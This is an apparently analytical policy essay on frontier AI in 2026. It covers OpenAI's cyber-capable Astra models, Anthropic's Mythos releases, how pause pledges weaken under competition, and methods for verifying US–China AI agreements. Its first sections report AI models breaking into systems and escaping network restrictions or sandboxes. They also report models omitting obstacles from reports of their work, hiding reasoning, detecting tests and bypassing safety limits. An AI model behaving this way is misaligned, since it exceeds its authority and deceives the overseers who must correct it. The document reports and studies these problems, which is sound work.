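OpenAI soon had a more powerful model, Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards during training: the evidence about Astra, and an incident in July when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into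 the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

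OpenAI was rationing access, but it had an incentive to let that group grow. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra designed to stay within the permitted scope of vulnerability research (Riley 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

Meanwhile, the main worry had shifted from what customers might do with a model to what the model might do by itself. An internal research model got past the restrictions on its network access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The company had promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It then cut off internet access for the models in training. This was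 at least a definite change, but OpenAI again decided for itself that it was enough.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a second fault, in how the model reported its work to users.

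The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out seven weeks later. In one of OpenAI's tests, it ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). It did not defeat any fully protected target. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber requests and admitted that this made the model less useful than its predecessor even for legitimate security work.

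According to the safety documents, GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than before to leave out obstacles when it reported on its work, and in early tests it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to bypass its rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the model would refuse and was still investigating the omissions, which look uncomfortably similar to one of the faults that led it to hold back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have fixed the more serious problem of models exceeding their authority, but outsiders can't compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.1 because GPT-6.1 was never released.

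### Releases and doubts in November

Anthropic had continued to release its models in pairs. In September it offered Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to trusted organisations (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026)). It released another pair on 9 November, and by then any organisation doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply for the less restricted model (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)). Seven months earlier, only about 50 chosen partners had access to Mythos-class models with fewer safeguards.

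According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version, Fable 5.2, also blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally robust. Customers can easily notice that fewer requests are blocked, but they cannot check whether the safeguards are as robust as before. METR, which evaluates AI models, was one of three outside organisations that tested the underlying model before release.

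Anthropic also tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. It weakened the sandbox and set tasks that a model could, in most cases, solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. However, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier models had, which the company conceded makes real behaviour harder to predict.

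On 24 November Axios reported concerns from more than two dozen people familiar with unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said the models were much better at mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control, and that some had hidden their reasoning or bypassed safety limits in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep the strongest models inside the companies, release them only for certain uses, or stop training new ones. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) stressed that neither company had decided to take any of these steps for its whole next generation of models.

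Keeping such a model private helps against malicious customers but much less against a model that breaks rules on its own. The United States could store its few atomic bombs until it had agreed on safeguards, because the bombs could not act by themselves. Anthropic told Axios that a model in internal use was not safe just because the public could not reach it, and that it had delayed one stage of training to improve security. The longer a company waits to release a model, the more its internal controls matter, and outsiders know least about these controls.

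### Competitive pressure

Before these events, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy it had published in 2023 and dropped its pledge to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It reasoned that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up more dangerous.

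OpenAI's April 2025 clause on rivals is somewhat stricter about procedure. OpenAI committed to adjusting its requirements in response to a less careful developer's release only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

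Such clauses make sense if a rival would cause the harm anyway, because a company that gave up its place at the front would lose money and influence without preventing anything. But the promises lapse when competitors are close, which is when companies are most tempted to hurry. In June OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.6 Sol performed on a par with Mythos Preview, less than three months after Anthropic had announced it. If so, neither company had much of a lead, and each could cite the other as a reason not to stop. Each would also judge for itself whether the other's safeguards were comparable.

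AI companies' record on withholding models in 2026 is better than their policies would suggest. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while competing with Anthropic for the same business customers. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic told Axios that it would slow development or delay a release when necessary, even at a financial loss. Both companies gave something up by holding back these models, so their decisions are better evidence of their willingness to do so than a promise would be.

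The pauses were also short. OpenAI's halt in September lasted less than two weeks, and the company was selling a replacement for GPT-6.1 within two months. Bloomberg noted that the replacement arrived days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing does not prove why OpenAI released the model, but some employees told Axios they feared management would put commercial interests first. A company under such pressure can wait a few weeks for a safeguard much more easily than it can wait years.

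Both companies said that slowing development would make sense. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until someone finds a reliable way to control them, but his proposal did not commit OpenAI to stopping. This is close to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm would rather stop if its rivals did but keeps going while it can't be sure that they will.

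### How much time withholding buys

A company that holds back a model gains time only until someone else offers the same abilities without the safeguards. Open-weight models measured in 2026 were about four months behind the best closed models overall. Two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

A lag of four months from the announcement of Mythos Preview in early April would have ended in early August, and a lag of seven months in early November. The general lag is an average over many abilities, so it is a rough guide to any one model. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months gives a window from December 2026 to June 2027. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* noted that as the ban on Fable 5 ended, a Chinese model had just matched a leading American one on important cybersecurity tests. Those results do not show that the Chinese model matched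 Mythos 5.

The restraints of 2026 were substantial relative to a four-month lead. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about a sixth of that time, and the 30 days of government review in the June order would take up a quarter. Each delay leaves defenders less time to benefit from public access before attackers have something comparable, unless the defenders already have the model, as the Glasswing partners did.

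How defenders use a delay matters more than its length. Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing flaws now took longer than finding them. If software makers had to repair 10,000 serious flaws, they would have to finish about 83 a day to be done in four months, or about 47 a day to be done in seven. Their customers would then have to install the repairs. A delay of a few months can therefore protect the most important systems, if their owners start with those, but is unlikely to protect everything.

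Copying may shorten the lead further. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a better one, which costs less than developing the same abilities independently. American officials have accused Chinese firms of copying American models this way, which the Chinese government denies. In June 2026, Kundu noted, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of illegally extracting abilities from Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim and holds most of the evidence, because the records of suspicious accounts are its own.

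If the allegations are true, structured access is harder to revoke fully than it appears, because a customer that has collected enough answers can use them to train a model it controls completely. The usual four-month lag would also partly reflect how soon rivals can start copying a new release, so a model open only to a couple of hundred vetted organisations might stay ahead for longer.

The safeguards on a public model may also make its most dangerous abilities harder to copy. When Fable 5 blocks a cyber request, an older and weaker model answers instead, so someone trying to copy Fable 5's cyber abilities by asking it thousands of questions mostly collects the weaker model's answers.

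## 2024–2026: whether AI safeguards can be verified, and the US–China dispute

In September 2026 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told Fox News why he opposed a deal with China to slow the development of AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, where Washington and Moscow had found ways to check each other's promises.

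The lack of trust need not matter much, because, as Schelling argued, enemies can make bargains without it. It matters more whether anyone can verify an AI agreement, and specialists disagree about that. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI assessed AI risk for the US government, expects Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate after an AI disaster. But in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Shapira that nobody yet has the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped.

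Whether an agreement can be verified depends heavily on what the two sides promise. No inspector could check a promise to develop AI safely, because nobody agrees on what that requires. In an early survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore used limits on training compute as a stand-in. They thought a rule requiring proof that a model is safe might be better, but that the science was too undeveloped to support one.

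On 24 November 2026, researchers from the United States, China and Europe published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They also start by turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims". They sort the ways of checking these claims into infrastructure-based, proof-based and oversight-based verification, in which inspectors examine, roughly, the equipment, the computation and the people respectively.

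| Method | Claim it can check | How a cheat might get round it | What else the inspector learns | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | A country's AI chips are where it says they are | Smuggled chips, or chips bought before the count began | Who has how much computing power, and where | Makers keep sales records; remote location checks are new |
| Inspecting data centres | A site holds the declared equipment and nothing else | Small or disguised sites | Layout, suppliers and physical weak points | Possible now if the host agrees |
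| Monitoring power and networks | Chips are serving customers, not training a large model | Disguising the work or spreading it over several sites | When and how hard the chips work, and perhaps customers' data | Meters and network taps exist, but not a version that both rivals trust |
| Mechanisms in chips | A chip ran an approved program | Tampering, or using older chips | Little, if the design is sound | Partly available, but not built to resist a government that owns the chip |
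| Proofs about training or use | A model came from the declared code and data | Doing the forbidden work on undeclared chips | Code, data and weights, unless a sealed facility does the checking | Mostly research |
| Model evaluations | A model has a particular ability, or its safeguards resist known attacks | Submitting a different model, or one that holds back in tests | What the model can do | Routine, with the developer's consent |
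| Embedded evaluators | A developer follows agreed rules during training | Moving the work to another team or site | Almost everything | Two American companies have promised them |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Nobody is running a secret project | Intimidation, or telling very few people | Whatever the person knows, including unrelated secrets | Available now, but weakest in closed states |

### Chips, buildings and electricity

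Inspectors can count chips most easily if they start at the factory, because few companies make the best ones. The maker gives each chip a serial number, the buyer reports where it has installed it, and inspectors check whether a random sample of chips is there. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. Inspectors who check 300 have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the country has moved only eight, they must check more than 31,000 to have the same chance.

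A server can also check a chip's rough location remotely. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. Nvidia announced optional location software in December 2025, and the Chip Security Act would require something similar if Congress passed it.

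None of this helps with undeclared chips. Smugglers had taken many thousands into China by 2024, so inspectors who began an inventory now would have to find those first or accept that an unknown number were missing from it.

Large data centres are much easier to find than loose chips. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 50,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 American homes. Satellite images can show the building, the cooling plant and the power lines. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* calls this kind of monitoring "moderately transparent" and adds that an agreement could require a known site to produce logs of its work.

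Inspectors then need permission to go inside. Scher and Thiergart emphasised that physical access can often make up for technical tools that do not work yet, so some of the obstacles are political. But governments may not use even the access they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which cannot refuse. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no member has ever used this right.

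Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can try to tell what the chips are doing. When a company trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same task and constantly exchange results, whereas smaller groups of chips answer separate requests when it serves customers. These activities produce different patterns in electricity use and network traffic, which an inspector could observe by reading a power meter or attaching a tap that copies traffic from the cables. Governments could also agree to limit the capacity of the cables between groups of chips, which would hamper large training runs but leave service to customers mostly unaffected.

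The patterns have become less distinct, however, because developers now do much of their training by having a model produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones. A model producing these answers looks a lot like one serving customers. Scher thinks it would be fairly simple to classify what chips are doing if an agreement banned all new training, but he expects most realistic bans to be harder to apply because they would allow some training and forbid the rest.

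Chip designers could build the monitor into the chip. A small secure processor would sign statements about which program was running, and inspectors would check the signature. Recent Nvidia chips have a similar feature, which lets a customer such as a bank confirm that a cloud company is running its program on genuine hardware. Nvidia designed the feature to protect customers from a dishonest cloud company. Defending it against a government that owns the chip is much harder, because the government can take the chip apart in a laboratory.

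China also has to consider who makes the chip. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. An American mechanism that reassured the US government might therefore alarm the Chinese government, even if it contained nothing hidden.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests reducing this problem by putting narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres, separate from the AI chips. Each side's engineers can examine a simple device far more thoroughly than a chip with 80 billion transistors. The scheme also needs a data centre that both sides have checked and that can process secret information without revealing it. The scheme would cost more than using features already in the chip, but neither country would have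 to rely on the other's chipmaker.

### Proofs and tests

Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model only with approved code and data. At regular intervals during training, it could record a hash of the model's weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training, and check whether the resulting weights produce the same hashes.

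If a developer has faked 20 of 1,000 intervals, repeating 150 of the 1,000 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one fake. The chance falls to 15 per cent if only one interval is fake. Repeating 150 intervals takes 15 per cent of the original computing, which is expensive for a frontier model. Inspectors also have to tolerate small differences, because two sets of chips may round their calculations differently, and a clever cheat could try to keep fakes within that tolerance.

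No company would send its weights to a rival government so that the training could be repeated there. It could instead be repeated in the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. Mathematical proofs that reveal nothing except that a claim is true would avoid the problem, but they need so much extra computing that nobody can yet use them for frontier training.

Proofs could also show that the model customers use is the one that passed its tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists this among the claims that governments might need to check in a slowdown. Amodo builds verification tools and so stands to gain from demand for them, but it concedes that companies and governments have not yet settled which claims matter most. *If you can't trust then verify*, which describes a draft scheme for checking what happens inside an adversary's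 data centre, includes a request for help from interested readers, which suggests the work is at an early stage.

With all these methods, as with nuclear accounting, a small unaccounted share of a large total can still be useful. In a month, 100,000 H100s can do about $10^{26}$ calculations at typical efficiency. If inspectors can account for 97 per cent of that work, the remaining 3 per cent is about $3\times 10^{24}$ calculations. That is far too few for a secret model at the $10^{26}$ threshold, but enough for about 3,000 experiments of $10^{21}$ calculations each.

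Evaluations test the finished model. If testers get it to break into a protected system, they know it can, but failure doesn't prove that it can't. They may have missed the right method, the developer may have trained the model to hold back, or the model may have recognised the test. Harack and colleagues list the greater difficulty of proving negative claims among the main problems of verification. Scher writes that setting an upper bound on an AI's capabilities "is not currently feasible".

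Inspectors could still test models for signs of violations. If an agreement has frozen computing and research, an unexplained improvement in test results suggests that someone is breaking it. Scher warns that this sign would be unreliable, because researchers cannot predict well how a change in training will affect what a model can do. Inspectors also could not test a model that its owner kept secret.

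### Evaluators, interviews and whistleblowers

Governments already make companies report on their own models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's scientific advisers, warns that such reports do not replace outside oversight. An evaluator embedded in the company would provide more outside oversight, with an employee's access while a model is in training. American nuclear regulators have similarly kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

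Shapira's notes to *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027* describe an outside assessment by METR, in October 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that progress was running at about twice the earlier rate, with roughly 80 per cent of it due to AI. Rival governments would badly want to know such a figure, but nobody could reliably work it out from satellite photographs.

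Finding enough trustworthy evaluators may be difficult. The panel on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed METR's "monopoly on trust" and the $10 million available to CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher on the panel, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, so an evaluator with full access might still be unable to tell whether a company had slowed down.

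An evaluator also sees only the company that admits him. To find a secret project, governments would rely mainly on spies, interviews and whistleblowers, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective methods. He suggests secure channels for informants, asylum for their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010. (He also considers lie detectors, while admitting that scientists have not established that they work for screening.)

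A large project is hard to keep secret. If 500 people know about it and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. With 20 people, the chance is less than 10 per cent. The chances are probably lower in China, where informants risk far more, so relying on informants is more likely to expose a secret American project than a Chinese one. It will also become less effective in both countries as AI does more of the research, because AI systems can replace people who might have reported the project.

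### Large training runs and small experiments

Inspectors would find it much harder to detect research into better training methods than to detect a large training run. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or roughly $10^{21}$ calculations. Eight H100s can do that many in under four days, drawing about as much power as a fast home car charger. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small in the world.

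Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and some of the most valuable show their full benefit only at scale. A secret team would eventually want a big cluster to test its ideas and an even bigger one to use them. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for every large training run and look for methods that nobody has published or declared. A team could still invent a method in secret, but it would risk exposure by using it in a known data centre.

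He catalogues 28 such measures, from code reviews to sting operations, against three kinds of violator: a secret state programme, an established company, and a determined academic. The state programme worries him most because it might have its own hidden data centre. Such a programme now also needs rare experts, and he estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier work, but once AI can do the research, the programme will need only the chips.

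Inspectors don't need a perfect method if they use several together. If five methods each have a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation and fail independently, the combined chance is 92 per cent. But they may not fail independently. Undeclared sites matter much more than weaknesses in any one device because a hidden data centre could defeat the chip monitors, the power meters and the training proofs all at once. That would leave only two methods and lower the chance to 64 per cent.

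Researchers differ on how soon the tools could be ready. Harack and colleagues believe that some schemes would be workable after a concerted effort, and that research now would reduce the cost and the security worries. Scher thinks governments could easily set up interviews, whistleblower channels and signed declarations of compliance, but that verifying how chips are used needs much more development. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt and so has reason to hope that verification is possible, but he is uncertain how easy it would be. Shih and colleagues likewise say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable ones will take more testing.

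Funding verification research would help under almost any policy. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether a slowdown would do more good than harm, but they still want the United States to speed up this research so that the country can make an agreement later if it needs one.

Sacks was right about a ban on AI research, which nobody could verify with confidence in 2026, but too pessimistic about large data centres, which governments can already find and, with consent, inspect. The main parts of a system for checking limits on what happens inside those data centres exist separately, but nobody has put them together and had a rival government try to defeat them.

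### Amodei's call to slow down

Sacks was responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published on 12 September. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and eventually cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei told CBS that the longer-term goal was a "speed limit" on AI progress agreed with China, which he thought would probably be very difficult to achieve.

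Amodei also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. This makes sense from the American point of view because a longer lead leaves more room to slow down, and Fist and colleagues favour extending the lead for much the same reason. But to the Chinese government, Amodei was asking China to accept a limit while the United States held it back.

Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it might help China. Sacks told CBS News that if American companies paused, the Chinese "will race ahead" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In May he had called talks with China worthwhile but likely to achieve only limited results, Fox Business reported in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. He thought the two countries might agree on cyber standards because neither wanted rogue actors to use the models.

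Some Americans wanted to stop China from competing in AI before slowing down themselves. NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that Bannon, a broadcaster and former Trump aide, proposed cutting China off from American technology so that Washington could take its time over regulation, perhaps through something like the Atomic Energy Commission. He assumed that Chinese AI depends on American help for everything. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never accept an agreement that leaves it permanently second. Salib would use the threat of throttling China's progress to bring about a mutual slowdown, which at least gives Beijing something in return for agreeing.

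### What Chinese officials and scholars said

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules were equally effective for American companies. Washington and Beijing thus each wanted evidence of the other's restraint before offering their own, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1946.

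Other Chinese figures were more favourable. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence forum in Beijing that the need for cooperation on AI was growing. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that others could use AI to attack China's critical infrastructure, and singled out powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. His warning fits the official complaint about American firms, but it also gives China a reason to want those firms under control.

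Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argued for verification in an August article, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). She began with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions. Chinese scholars, including Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying, also helped write the joint paper of November. The two publications are evidence that some people in China take verification seriously, though neither commits the Chinese government to anything.

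Chinese regulators have begun to name dangers similar to those that worry Amodei. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao describes the third version of an official safety framework, which covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. The framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let officials inspect training data and algorithms, but mainly for services offered to the public. They do not require laboratories to host outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, and neither did American law in September.

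In July, China also launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Some observers saw it as a response to the American-led Pax Silica. Each power now led its own group of countries going into the negotiations.

### From the incident channel to Shenzhen

The two governments had talked about AI before without much success. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a single round of talks in Geneva in 2024, to which Beijing sent foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts. Later that year Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the summit had produced a new AI dialogue, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia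 Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. By mid-September the dialogue had made little progress.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then held weekend talks with the Chinese side. When Xi visited the White House later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

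Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

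No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is broader than Bessent's version and does not mention military action. It is also close to a Chinese government white paper on arms control, which had already called for keeping weapon systems under human control, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

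Neither government explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent did not define "major" or say what a human would have to do to count as involved, so an officer with three seconds to approve a target chosen by a computer could count.

According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump then spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but insisted that whoever wins the AI race wins. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and argued that the best defence was to keep American laboratories at the frontier. Both governments had become somewhat more willing to discuss shared risks, but neither had offered to limit its own most advanced AI or admit inspectors. The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

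### Which agreements need strong verification

An incident channel needs very little checking. A government that receives a warning can protect its own systems at once, and the sender has little to gain from a false alarm. Governments made a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents in 1986, after Chernobyl. The weakness is that a country can hide an accident, and the other side can't tell from its silence whether one has happened. Even then, the other side is no worse off than without the channel.

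Sharing test methods resembles the American decision to tell Moscow about coded locks for nuclear weapons. Each country gains if the other notices a dangerous model sooner, even if neither can confirm that the other is using the tests. The main risk is that describing a test also reveals which abilities a government is looking for, or how a developer could train a model to pass.

The Shenzhen understanding is nearly impossible to verify. A drone that waits for permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and an engineer could change the setting in minutes. Inspectors would have to read the software of working weapons, which no military is likely to allow. Harack and colleagues therefore expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules on weapons that use AI.

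Commanders have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, and this may sustain the promise in peacetime. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure and without clear limits may rely on AI recommendations. The temptation would be greatest in a war, when each side would also be least able to check whether the other was keeping the promise.

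An agreement discussed in War on the Rocks would require the United States and China to give advance notice of any training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. This would need real inspection, but perhaps not a perfect system, because both could keep developing AI and would therefore lose less if the other cheated than they would under a cap. The agreement makes sense if both countries expect any lead to be temporary. A country that thought a short lead could become permanent would have good reason to hide its progress.

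The inspectors would also need to work quickly. A run of $10^{26}$ calculations takes about 58 days on 50,000 H100s, so a monthly visit might catch it before it finishes. On 500,000 H100s it takes less than six days, so only continuous monitoring could catch it.

A cap on training or a halt to research requires much more verification, because a side that cheated might overtake one that had stopped. Scher estimates informally that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress were proportional to effort, a year's worth of progress would then take 10 to 100 years. He calls the figure speculative, and a secret programme with capable AI researchers of its own could move much faster. The monitoring could also do harm, because a government could use the same search warrants and software to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

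Negotiators faced a comparable choice over nuclear tests in 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a scientific calculation. Both were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. The two sides failed to agree and settled for a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have required inspections.

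The equivalent for AI would be to limit large training runs and leave small experiments alone. But those experiments keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so the limit would have to keep falling and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres.
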